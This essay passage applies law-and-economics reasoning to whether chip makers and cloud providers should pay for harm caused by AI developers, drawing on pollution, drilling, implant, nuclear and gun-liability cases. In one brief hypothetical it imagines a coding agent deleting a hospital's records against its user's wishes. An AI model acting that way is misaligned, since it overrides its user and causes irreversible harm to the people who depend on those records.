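A company whose assets are worth less than the harm it could cause will spend too little on safety. It stops spending when another dollar would cut its own expected loss by less than a dollar, and it can't lose more than its assets. Shavell showed that a company with few enough assets takes no care at all, and that above that level, care rises with wealth.

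Such a company also takes on too many risky projects. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it counts only the $100 million it could lose. The utility has little reason to buy insurance, either. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else.

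Large companies can also go bankrupt without paying in full for the harm they caused. Under the 1980 Superfund law, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) lists claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Assarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of each claim.

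### A $100 billion example

Suppose an AI developer's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $100 billion of harm. The developer could pay $20 billion before going bankrupt. A precaution costing $200 million, perhaps several months of extra testing, would cut the chance to 0.5%.

The precaution costs the developer $200 million and reduces expected harm by 0.5% of $100 billion, or $500 million, so society should want it. But it reduces the developer's expected payments by only 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million, so the developer doesn't take it.

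Suppose the law makes the developer's cloud provider pay the remaining $80 billion. The precaution saves the provider 0.5% of $80 billion, or $400 million. If the provider can check whether the developer has taken the precaution, it will insist on the precaution. It could refuse to rent to developers that haven't taken it, or pay them to do so. A discount of $150 million would leave the developer $50 million better off and the provider $250 million better off.

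The developer should still pay first, because if the provider paid the whole $100 billion, the developer would no longer have even $100 million at stake to make it careful. Hay and Spier reached the same conclusion for judgment-proof users, that the user should pay as much as possible and the manufacturer should pay the rest.

If the provider cannot check whether the developer has taken the precaution, it has to assume the developer has not. Its expected liability is then 1% of $80 billion, so it adds about $800 million to its price. Careful and careless developers would pay the same surcharge, so taking the precaution would still save a developer only $100 million. The provider would now pay the victims, but the catastrophe would be just as likely as before.

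| | Spent on the precaution | Developer expects to pay victims | Provider expects to pay victims | Expected harm nobody pays for | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer is liable | $0 | $200m | $0 | $800m | $1,000m |
| Provider covers the rest and can check | $200m | $100m | $400m | $0 | $700m |
| Provider covers the rest but cannot check | $0 | $200m | $800m | $0 | $1,000m |

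The surcharge does have one useful effect, which is to stop projects that aren't worth the risk. Suppose a model would earn its developer $600 million before counting any harm, and its expected harm is $1 billion. If only the developer is liable, it expects to pay victims $200 million and goes ahead. An $800 million surcharge stops the project. This is the right outcome because, even with the precaution, the model would cost society $700 million, more than the developer would earn.

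But the surcharge also stops some projects that should go ahead. A model that would earn $850 million is worth building with the precaution, at a total cost of $700 million. A provider that could check for the precaution would let the project proceed. A provider that could not would add its $800 million surcharge to the developer's $200 million of expected payments, and the developer would give up because the $1 billion total exceeds what the model would earn.

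Shavell found much the same about insurance. If insurers can see how careful their customers are and charge them accordingly, compulsory insurance leads to the right amount of care. If they can't, a fully covered company may take less care than it would with no insurance, because it no longer risks even its own assets. A cloud provider that has to cover its customers' unpaid damages is in effect an insurer that also owns the servers. Owning the servers helps if the provider can learn about the risk from them.

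### Suppliers have to be able to pay too

The cloud provider in the example also has to have $80 billion. Suppose the developer rents from a neocloud that could pay only $5 billion. Together the two companies could lose $25 billion, so the precaution would save them $125 million but cost $200 million. They would skip it even if the neocloud could check everything. The savings match the cost only when the companies have $40 billion to lose between them. Nvidia could cover $80 billion with less than two quarters' profit, but CoreWeave could not, because it is losing money.

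Worse, the neocloud would be the cheapest place to run a dangerous model. It would add only $50 million (1% of $5 billion) to its price, while a provider rich enough to pay for the harm would add $800 million. A liability rule that ignored this would push the riskiest customers towards the companies least able to compensate victims.

The example has so far assumed strict liability. Suppose the law uses a negligence rule instead, and courts reliably treat the $200 million precaution as reasonable care. If the developer with $20 billion skips the precaution, it faces expected damages of $200 million (1% of $20 billion). If it takes the precaution, it owes no damages. Both options cost the same, so a slightly richer developer would take the precaution, whereas under strict liability it would need $40 billion. Shavell found that, in general, negligence gives poorer companies a stronger reason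 to be careful than strict liability does, because taking care removes all their liability.

That result depends on courts knowing what the precaution was. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety practices, much as they ask whether a driver was drunk or texting. He doesn't expect them to ask whether the company should have built that kind of system at all, just as they don't ask whether a driver's trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. The months of extra testing might not yet be an established practice. A negligence rule also does less to discourage risky projects, because a careful developer can go ahead without paying for the remaining harm.

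### Good customers and bad customers

The provider in the example had one customer, but real providers have thousands, most of them harmless. A provider that cannot tell which customers are harmful has to spread the cost of the harm over all of them.

Hay and Spier give a simple example of what can go wrong. A product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 buyers, 99 are harmless and would pay up to $12.99 for it. The other does $300 of harm, has no money to compensate for it, and would pay up to $310.01 for the product. If manufacturers aren't liable, the price is $10 and everybody buys.

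Making manufacturers liable for harm can drive away harmless customers and keep the dangerous one. Suppose a product sells for $10, and one of every 100 buyers causes $300 of harm with it. Liable manufacturers expect to pay $3 per product sold, so they raise the price to $13. If the 99 harmless buyers won't pay that, they leave, and the price rises to $310, which the harmful buyer still pays.

Hay and Spier chose their numbers to make the point, and the result depends on which customers care more about price. If the harmful buyers had been the first to leave, liability would have worked well. In cloud computing, a student training a small model for a thesis is likely to give up if the price doubles, while a scammer who makes $50,000 from each rented server would hardly notice. But people who use stolen credit cards to rent GPUs for mining cryptocurrency might leave as soon as a provider asks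 for identification, which would hardly bother the student. This is an argument for checking customers rather than charging all of them more.

Kathryn Spier, one of the economists behind the gun example, later wrote *Holding Platforms Liable* with Xinyu Hua. It reaches a similar conclusion about platforms that connect businesses with people they may hurt. If the businesses can pay for the harm they do, the platform doesn't need to be liable. If they can't, liability gives the platform reason to raise its prices, which drives away some harmful businesses, and to spend money on finding and removing the others. The paper also finds that it is sometimes better to make the platform pay only part of what the businesses can't, since a platform that pays all of it may spend too much on screening.

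A cloud provider resembles such a platform because it has a continuing relationship with its customers and can remove them. A chip maker is more like the manufacturer in the earlier model, where Hay and Spier assumed the manufacturer could not control how buyers used its products. It can only change the product or the price. The case for liability is therefore weaker for Nvidia than for CoreWeave, although Nvidia is much better able to pay.

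Hay and Spier were also unsure where liability should stop. The bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 was made of fertiliser and diesel fuel and carried in a rented truck. They asked whether the suppliers of all three should have been liable for the 168 deaths. An AI catastrophe would raise the same question about TSMC, the memory makers and the electricity company.

### Can liability make customers more careless?

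*How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) found that making a bank liable for a borrower's accidents can lead to more of them. Suppose a chemical company will have $100 million at the end of the year, or nothing if it has an accident. It owes the bank $50 million, so it has $50 million to lose. A new law makes the bank liable for accidents, and the bank raises the repayment to $70 million to cover the risk. The company now has only $30 million to lose, so it has less reason to prevent an accident. Pitchford concluded that lenders should bear only part of the liability.

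Surcharges could also reduce how much the AI developer saves by taking the precaution. A year's surcharge of $800 million would cut its assets from $20 billion to $19.2 billion, and the precaution would then save it $96 million instead of $100 million. Ten years of surcharges would cost $8 billion, and if the developer could not pass them on to its own customers, the saving would fall to $60 million.

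Several economists dispute parts of this. In *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, Bellon (2021) explains that Pitchford assumed that banks compete hard for borrowers, that they can't specify safety measures in the loan contract, and that every accident bankrupts the borrower. If a bank has more bargaining power than the borrower, it can offer cheaper credit as a reward for avoiding accidents. If small spills happen first, the bank can penalise the borrower for them before a big one occurs.

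Penalising small accidents helps prevent large ones only if the same measures prevent both. That may be true of chemical plants, where a badly maintained pipe can leak a little or a lot. I am less sure it would be true if a cloud provider fined developers for minor AI incidents. A developer could avoid fines by training its chatbot to stop insulting people, which would do nothing to stop someone using it to attack a power grid.

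### What happened when parent companies stopped being liable

Evidence on pollution suggests that these incentives change what companies do. A parent company does not usually have to pay a subsidiary's debts, but under Superfund some US federal appeals courts made parents pay for a bankrupt subsidiary's clean-up if they merely had the power to control it. Other courts required more. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as the operator of a site only if it had run the site directly.

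That ruling changed the law in some parts of the country and left it much the same in others. Akey and Appel used EPA records for 6,953 parent companies to compare plants in the two areas before and after the ruling. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, so that a change in one company's fortunes or one chemical's popularity would not distort the results.

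Plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5% to 9% over the next five years, relative to other plants. They also cut back by 15% to 17% on production changes that reduce pollution. Akey and Appel found no sign that the plants produced more or employed more people, so extra business doesn't explain the increase. It occurred mostly in subsidiaries less able to pay their debts, as Shavell's theory predicts. Share prices of the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time of the oral arguments.

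The effect is fairly modest, which suggests that liability is one of several things that keep companies careful. The effect may be larger than any effect on cloud providers, because a parent company can replace a subsidiary's managers and read its accounts.

A bank is a closer match for a cloud provider, since both have contracts with their customers but don't control them. Bellon studied what happened when banks stopped being liable for their borrowers' pollution. In 1990, the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia ruled that a bank could be liable for cleaning up a site it held as collateral just for being able to influence how the borrower handled waste. Congress overrode the ruling in 1996. This reduced banks' liability more in those three states than elsewhere, so Bellon compared plants there with plants in the rest of the country.

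Pollution rose in the three states. If Pitchford's concern had dominated, it should have fallen, because credit would have become cheaper. According to the latest version, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), companies whose lenders faced less liability cut their investment in reducing pollution by 14.7%, with only small effects on production and jobs. The 2021 draft estimated a fall of 36.64% in one kind of pollution reduction, so the direction is more certain than the size. Liable banks had charged more, and may also have lent for shorter periods so that they could review borrowers more often.

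The 1996 law also listed what a bank could do without becoming liable, including inspecting a plant and putting environmental conditions in a loan. Banks were therefore free to monitor their borrowers, but the borrowers still polluted more. A similar protection for cloud providers would remove their legal reason not to inspect customers' work, but a provider with nothing at stake might still not inspect it.

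### Texas drillers

Oil and gas wells can pollute groundwater, and a small driller can go bankrupt instead of paying for the damage. In 2001 Texas began to require drillers to buy coverage for damage they could not pay for themselves. Insurers set the price based on a driller's finances and safety record.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to compare small and large drillers. The rule should have affected large drillers much less, because they already had enough money to lose. After June 2001, violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers, while large drillers' violations hardly changed over the two years on either side of the rule (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019).

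Small drillers also produced less, and those with the worst environmental records left the business. Most of their production moved to larger companies with better records. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks it may have been doing more harm than good, which would make it comparable to the $600 million model.

Insurers could do this because a driller's past violations are on file with the state and help predict future ones. An AI developer has no comparable record for catastrophes, since it has presumably never caused one. The requirement can also be too strict. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that such rules may keep out companies that have little money but would have been worth letting in. Bonds and insurance cost more than the expected damage because someone must assess the risk, and the extra cost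 can be a heavy burden on a small company.

Drillers can also respond by moving the risk to another company. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that low-value wells are especially likely to end up with low-value companies. Once transferred, wells are less likely to be plugged, the step that stops an abandoned well from leaking. An AI company facing new liability could do something similar by training its riskiest models in a subsidiary with few assets, on computers rented from a heavily indebted neocloud.

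### Would large AI companies be careful anyway?

Sceptics of AI liability argue that the leading companies already have plenty of reason to avoid a disaster. A model that did $1 billion of damage would be terrible for Microsoft even if nobody sued, because customers would leave and regulators would step in.

This is a good objection to the $20 billion in the example. A developer's decision depends on everything it would lose in a catastrophe, including the value of its future business. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion in October 2025. If OpenAI expected a catastrophe to destroy it, it would have more to lose than the victims. The precaution would save it 0.5% of $500 billion, or $2.5 billion, so it would willingly spend $200 million.

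But a catastrophe would not necessarily destroy the developer. Investigators might never trace an attack to its model, or a court might blame only the attackers. If the developer therefore expected to lose 4% of its value on average, its stake would be $20 billion again. Hay and Spier make the same point about users who are rich but unlikely to be held responsible. Making a supplier cover whatever the developer can't pay would do nothing if the developer is never held liable. Friedman (2025) concedes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that the proposal to make AI developers cover one another's unpaid damages has little effect if courts rarely find the first developer liable.

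Some disasters would also cost far more than any company could pay. Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the chance of a $16 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $80 billion to society but only $2.5 billion to a company worth $500 billion, so the company would turn down a precaution that cost $5 billion.

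Taking more care can also delay a release. Friedman argues that developers race because the first to release a very capable model may gain a lasting advantage. If three months of testing would cost OpenAI $3 billion in lost business, saving $2.5 billion would not justify the testing.

The pollution studies also count against the objection. The parent companies that Akey and Appel studied already had reputations to protect, but losing legal liability still led to more pollution, particularly among companies with publicly traded parents. An AI catastrophe would get far more attention than a leaking landfill, however, so reputation may matter more in AI.

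Nvidia and the large cloud companies can make the same objection. If a catastrophe led governments to bar the major AI developers from buying chips for a year, Nvidia would lose about $88 billion of gross profit based on the sales it expects, more than the $80 billion that the law in the example would make it pay. An executive who took that possibility seriously would already want the developer to take the $200 million precaution. But Nvidia has no way to check that the developer has taken it, and its executives may not believe that governments would stop the sales.

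The argument is much weaker for the man with the stolen passport, because his scams would not reduce demand for GPUs. The cloud provider is the first company in the chain with both the money to pay for the harm and a chance to check who he is.

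## Which industries protect suppliers from liability for what customers do?

Legislators sometimes shield suppliers from liability for harm their customers do, even when the supplier is richer than the customer. The US Congress has protected makers of nuclear reactors since 1957, suppliers of raw materials for medical implants since 1998, and gun makers since 2005. Its reasons differed, and some apply to AI much better than others.

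### Medical implants

Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints in the 1980s. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. Surgeons liked the implants at first, but later found that they were breaking up and that the bone around them was wasting away. In January 1990 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Vitek to warn surgeons against fitting any more, and in June Vitek filed for bankruptcy.

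Patients then sued DuPont, in 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses (Galasso and Luo, 2019, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*). DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million, and it had earned a few thousand dollars in total from selling the material. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants, and Dow Corning, a leading maker of those implants, went bankrupt in 1995.

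The component supplier rule protected DuPont in court, but the company still paid ten years of legal bills. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, and about 60% of the suppliers in an industry survey said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers. Suppliers gave up very little revenue by leaving, since polymer sales for implants were worth about 0.005% of what they earned from other industries.

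Galasso and Luo used this episode to test how suppliers' fear of lawsuits affects the industry they supply. They counted US medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 and compared categories that were mostly implants with categories of other devices, such as breathing equipment. They left out jaw and breast implants, since inventors might have given up on those simply because the products had failed. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends before 1990. After that, the average implant category produced about one patent a year, 36% fewer than the 1.54 it would have produced if it had kept pace with other devices.

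The fall might also have happened because patients became afraid of implants or because implant makers feared lawsuits against themselves. To test this, Galasso and Luo compared US companies with foreign ones, which sold to the same American patients and faced the same American courts but could buy materials more easily from suppliers abroad. Implant patenting fell significantly more among US companies. Hospital records also showed no sign of a drop in implant operations. The loss of suppliers is therefore the most likely explanation for much of the fall, though probably not all of it.

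DuPont kept patenting new polymers as before because nearly all its customers were in other industries. Most of the losses fell on implant makers and their patients. Galasso and Luo estimate that the devices nobody developed would have provided benefits worth at least $4.1 billion a year. Their estimate doesn't fully account for the injuries those devices might have caused, so the study is good evidence that supplier liability reduced invention but much weaker evidence that it left people worse off.

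Suing the company that made a device seems to do less harm to other products than suing its suppliers. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that after lawsuits against device makers, both the defendants and their rivals introduced fewer new products of the kind in dispute, but there was no such decline in other kinds of device, and patenting did not slow. The lawsuits against DuPont, a supplier, affected heart valves and artificial hips because the makers of those devices needed the same suppliers.

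Congress responded with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. The act gave two main reasons for protecting suppliers. Implants made up an extremely small part of their sales, and suppliers did not design, test or produce the finished devices. In his *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, Clinton said that suppliers had never been found liable but feared that defending themselves would cost far more than they earned from the materials.

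The law therefore focuses on getting suppliers out of court early. A supplier can ask the judge to dismiss the case before it has to hand over most of its documents. It can still be liable if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material did not meet the agreed specifications. The law does not cover claims over silicone gel in breast implants.

Congress also let judges bring a supplier back into the case if a patient wins against the implant maker but probably can't collect the full amount, provided that the supplier's own negligence or deliberate wrongdoing helped cause the injury. This is a form of residual liability, meaning a duty to pay what the company first responsible cannot. A supplier can also be liable if it and the implant maker are under common ownership and the maker can't pay. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a company to avoid liability by putting its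 riskiest models in a subsidiary with few assets, at least if the parent company rented the subsidiary its servers.

The protection took time to work. About a year after the law passed, Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers* reported only a modest improvement in supplies. Galasso and Luo found that implant patenting caught up with patenting of other devices four or five years after the law. They treat this as only suggestive evidence that the law helped, because implant makers had also been finding new materials and offering suppliers stronger indemnities.

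Data centre products bring in about 93% of Nvidia's revenue. If a new law made Nvidia partly liable for harm done by AI, it would object and raise its prices, but unlike DuPont, it could hardly give up that business.

Suppliers worried about liability are more likely to drop small customers in risky fields. Suppose a start-up that makes software for reading mammograms brings a large cloud company $50,000 of profit a year. If the cloud company thinks there is a 1-in-500 chance each year of lawsuits that would cost $40 million to fight, its expected legal bill is $80,000 a year, and it would do better to turn the start-up away. It would keep serving OpenAI, which is worth billions to it. Galasso and Luo suggest that AI and robotics are natural places for this problem, because many of the inventors are small companies that would go bankrupt if people sued them. Making infrastructure providers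 liable for every customer could therefore leave medical start-ups without suppliers, while the developers of the most powerful models kept theirs.

### Nuclear power

When Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s, electric utilities and reactor makers said they would need limits on their liability. An accident could have cost them more than they owned. Congress limited their liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has extended several times, most recently until 2065.

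The US Price-Anderson Act uses liability channelling, which means directing all claims, or their cost, to one company in the supply chain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a reactor's owner must assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public. In a severe accident, it must also give up most of its legal defences, so victims generally don't have to prove that it was careless. The owner's cover extends to anyone else who might be liable, including the company that designed the reactor. If a faulty valve caused the accident, victims could blame the valve's maker, but their compensation would still come from the reactor owners' cover.

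US nuclear liability cover has two layers. A reactor owner must buy $500 million of insurance for each site. The owners of all large US reactors split any damage above that equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer is worth about $15 billion, and a 5% surcharge can bring the total cover to about $16.3 billion. If an accident did $10 billion of damage, insurers would pay $500 million and owners would pay $100 million for each reactor, even those far from the accident. Owners can be charged at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the last of the money could take more than four years to arrive.

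Nobody has to pay anything above the limit unless Congress decides otherwise. The Congressional Research Service compares the limit with the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident, which involved three reactors and cost the public more than $90 billion. The limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, and these figures give that view some support. Supporters say victims would get their money faster and more reliably than through ordinary lawsuits.

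In 1979 one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available and advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. This is the largest payout in the scheme's history, so the second layer has never had to pay and nobody knows how well it would work.

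The owner's losses were much larger, since cleaning up the plant cost about $1 billion. The owner sued the reactor's maker, Babcock & Wilcox, and in 1983 settled for about $37 million in discounts on future goods and services. Price-Anderson protects a reactor maker from paying the public, but not from a customer's claim for a ruined plant. Cloud providers usually limit that sort of claim as well, as the AI contracts described earlier show.

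US utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Orders had already fallen from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and reactors were costing much more to build. The accident made things worse by bringing stricter rules and more public opposition. The earlier decline complicates the use of nuclear power as evidence that one disaster can destroy a supplier's market.

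The lost orders also hurt Westinghouse and General Electric, which had not made the reactor that melted down, so the backlash gave each maker only a weak reason to improve its own product. Regulators gave them a stronger incentive, because they have to approve a plant's design and can order changes. Plant operators also set up an institute in 1979 to inspect one another's plants. Congress had already decided in 1975 that operators should share the cost of accidents, so they probably set up the institute because of Three Mile Island and the threat of tougher regulation.

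The US government also combines protection with penalties for its own nuclear contractors. The Department of Energy covers their entire liability to the public, but it can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their directors and employees can face criminal penalties for knowingly breaking them. Some nuclear suppliers may also have to pay after an accident abroad. The United States belongs to an international fund that adds to compensation when a country's own scheme runs out, and since 2007 US law has required nuclear suppliers to provide the American contribution. As of February 2025, the government had not settled how to divide that contribution among them.

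*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that, of the industries it examines, nuclear power is the closest parallel to frontier AI, because both could do more damage than the industry could pay for. It suggests a bargain based on the Price-Anderson Act, in which a federal body would certify developers' safety practices and a liability cap would encourage developers to take part.

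The nuclear analogy works less well for the companies that supply AI developers. Every American reactor has a licensed operator, a known site and legally required insurance. If a criminal downloads a free model and runs it on rented servers, nobody obviously corresponds to the operator. Even for the largest models, the operator might be the developer, the company that put the model into a product, or the cloud provider that owns the data center.

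The pool of companies is also much smaller in AI than in nuclear power. If the five leading developers had to provide a second layer of $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, about 19 times as much as a reactor owner owes for each reactor. Google could easily pay that, but several of the others might not be able to. Congress could protect reactor makers from liability without leaving most victims unpaid because it had first made sure that someone else had the money. Protecting Nvidia and the cloud companies without first doing the same for AI would copy Price-Anderson's protection for suppliers but not its arrangements for paying victims.

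### India's experiment

India took a different approach to nuclear suppliers in 2010. Many Indians remembered the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, and thought that the company had paid far too little. India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act made a nuclear plant's operator compensate victims whether or not it was at fault, up to 15 billion rupees (roughly $170 million) for a large reactor. The operator could then recover money from a supplier. Toppo (2025), in *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill*, lists three situations where this applied:

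- the contract between them allowed it;
- defective equipment or materials caused the accident; or
- somebody caused the accident deliberately.

Other countries' laws generally do not include the rule on defective equipment, so a reactor maker there can protect itself by refusing to sign a contract that makes it responsible. Under the rule, a maker could owe money because of a defect even if its contract did not mention liability. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* describes the suppliers' exposure as open-ended and a key reason for foreign reactor companies' reluctance to enter India.

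The effect is hard to measure, because nobody has compared India with a suitable control group, as Galasso and Luo did for implants. American and French companies spent the next 15 years discussing large nuclear projects in India without building any, but Westinghouse's 2017 bankruptcy and the expense of the French projects may also explain this. Liability evidently discouraged some suppliers, but Russia's state nuclear company continued to build reactors in southern India, and India's own state company built others.

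India replaced the law in December 2025 with the SHANTI Act, which removes the rule on defective equipment. An operator can now recover from a supplier only if the contract allows it or somebody caused the accident on purpose. Operators' liability is capped at between 1 billion and 30 billion rupees (roughly $11 million to $330 million), depending on the size of the reactor, and the government is responsible for anything above the cap.

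The government presented the law as a way to bring in private companies and reach 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Bill* (2025). Sharma (2026), in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*, a paper for the Indian think tank Takshashila, welcomes the reform but describes it as diluting liability. South First's *Modi's SHANTI bill promises peace for nuclear suppliers* notes that the governing party, the BJP, had resisted weakening the supplier rule while in opposition in 2010. Reactors had not become safer or suppliers less able to prevent defects in the meantime, but the BJP was now in government and wanted the reactors.

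It is too early to tell whether India's removal of supplier liability will bring nuclear suppliers back. The government told Parliament in July 2026 that it had not yet licensed any private company because it was still drafting the rules (webindia123, *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted*, 2026). The draft rules it published in August would require operators to have insurance or other financial security (The Pioneer, *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators*, 2026) and would allow foreign reactor designs only if regulators in their country of origin had approved them (World Nuclear News, *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*, 2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects US companies to compete in India now, but notes that renewable energy with storage is usually cheaper than new nuclear plants (*Back in Play*).

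If India's 2010 rule had applied to AI, a cloud provider would have had to reimburse a developer for harm caused by faulty servers, whatever the contract said, but not for harm the developer's model caused on servers that worked properly. The rule that drove away reactor makers was therefore narrower than the residual liability discussed in the previous section. If only one country imposed that broader liability, cloud providers might leave sooner than reactor makers did, because they can often serve the same customers from data centres across the border.

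### Guns

Starting in 1998, dozens of American cities and counties sued gun makers over the cost of gun crime, including police work and hospital treatment. They argued that the makers knew some dealers were supplying criminals and kept selling through them. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson settled with the Clinton administration and several cities, agreeing to fit locks to its guns and to sell only through dealers that followed a code of conduct. Gun owners boycotted the company, and in 2001 its British parent, which had paid more than $100 million for it in 1987, sold it for about $15 million.

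Smith & Wesson's agreement is some of the best evidence that the threat of liability can make a manufacturer supervise the people who sell its products. It also shows that a company can suffer for doing this when its competitors don't.

In 2005, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which ended most lawsuits against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition over harm caused by people who used the products to break the law. Supporters argued that a business should not pay for a crime committed with a legal product that worked as intended, and that lawsuits could bankrupt an industry Americans depend on to exercise their constitutional right to own guns.

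The Act has six exceptions. People can still sue:

- someone convicted of knowingly supplying a gun for a violent or drug-related crime, if the crime harmed them;
- a seller that was negligent in handing a gun to a person likely to misuse it, or that negligently broke a safety law;
- a maker or seller that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if this caused the harm;
- a company that broke a contract or warranty on the gun; and
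- a maker whose defective gun injured somebody, unless the shot was a deliberate crime.

The US attorney general can also enforce federal gun laws in court.

The exception for companies that break sales or marketing laws is the most disputed. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, victims' families sued Remington, which owned the brand of rifle he used. They argued that its advertising had promoted the rifle for assaults on people, violating Connecticut's unfair trade practices law. The state's highest court let that claim go ahead in 2019, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. New York and several other states have since passed laws on how companies sell and market guns, partly to make use of the exception.

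Mexico also tried to use it in 2021, when it sued seven American gun makers and a wholesaler, arguing that they had helped dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers. Mexico has only one gun shop and issues few permits, but its drug cartels have many American guns. Mexico alleged that the makers kept supplying dealers they knew to be breaking the law, refused to impose controls on those dealers, and designed some guns to appeal to cartel members.

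In June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that gun makers had aided illegal gun sales, in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had not identified any specific illegal sale that the makers had helped with. Most makers sold to wholesalers, which sold to dealers, and the makers treated all dealers alike. Kagan reasoned that failing to police independent businesses did not amount to helping them commit crimes. She contrasted this with a 1943 case in which a drug company had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than any practice could lawfully use, and had encouraged him to buy more.

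Nvidia, which often sells through other companies to users it never meets, resembles the gun makers. A cloud provider would look more like the drug company if it kept renting servers to a customer it knew was running scams and offered that customer a discount for renting more.

The US Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act generally shields gun makers and sellers from liability for harm caused by someone's unlawful use of a gun, which corresponds to misuse of AI. If Congress copied the Act for computing, the new law would not obviously cover harm from misalignment. For example, if a coding agent deleted a hospital's records against its user's wishes, nobody would have used a sound product to commit a crime.

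The other difference is that a gun maker cannot switch off a gun after selling it. A liability shield based on that lack of control would be easier to justify for chip makers than for cloud companies, which can suspend their customers.

### Do the same reasons apply to AI?

Legislators had four different reasons for protecting suppliers in these cases, but rarely all four for any one industry. The table shows which reasons applied to each industry and which would apply to AI.

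| Reason for protection | Implant materials | Nuclear reactors | Guns | AI chips | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier provides a minor input | Yes | No | No | No | No, except for small customers |
| The supplier can't know which uses are dangerous | Largely | No | Disputed | Partly | Only if it doesn't look |
| A solvent, insured company pays victims instead | No | Yes, up to a cap | Rarely | For the richest developers | For the richest developers |
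| Legislators chose to protect the industry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not so far | Not so far |

Suppliers of minor inputs deserve protection because they earn too little from the customer to justify checking the product or fighting lawsuits. The clearest example is DuPont, which supplied about five cents' worth of Teflon for each jaw implant. This reason doesn't apply to infrastructure providers' sales to the largest AI developers, which earn them too much, but it does apply to a chip in a home robot or a small medical company that uses a tiny fraction of a provider's servers.

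A more promising defence for chip makers is that they don't know how their chips will be used. A chip that Nvidia sells today may pass through a wholesaler and a cloud company, and run hundreds of different models over several years. But Nvidia knows who is building the largest clusters, and its engineers sometimes help build them, so it can't plausibly claim to know nothing about those customers.

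A cloud provider can often find out what its customers are doing, unless it has signed a contract like CoreWeave's with OpenAI. DuPont had no practical way to track how its polymer was used in thousands of patients. If the law excused every supplier that did not know what its customers were doing, it would reward providers for not looking, just as a test based on actual knowledge does. The 1998 implant law avoids part of this problem because it allows a court to bring a negligent supplier back into the case when the victim can't collect from anyone else.

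The strongest reason for protecting a supplier is that another solvent company can pay instead, so victims are still compensated. This applies reasonably well when Google or Microsoft is the developer, though both also provide infrastructure and would gain little from being protected in that role. It applies badly to developers that Nvidia describes as lacking the credit to finance their own data centres, and not at all to an anonymous scammer. I know of no law that requires developers to insure against the harm their models might do to the public, as reactor owners must.

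The remaining explanation is political choice. Congress protected reactor makers because it wanted a nuclear industry, and gun makers because gun ownership has powerful supporters. Neither decision depended on showing that suppliers couldn't prevent harm. There was evidence that gun suppliers could have done more. Federal investigators reported in 2000 that about 1% of dealers had sold more than half of the guns that police traced to active dealers after crimes.

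India reversed its position on supplier liability within 15 years because it wanted suppliers to invest. Governments that compete for data centres may well protect Nvidia and the cloud companies for similar reasons. But in the United States, supplying a legal product through licensed businesses is not enough to win immunity. Congress gave none to the wholesalers that shipped opioid painkillers to pharmacies, and they have paid billions of dollars.

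## Which industries make suppliers answer for their customers?

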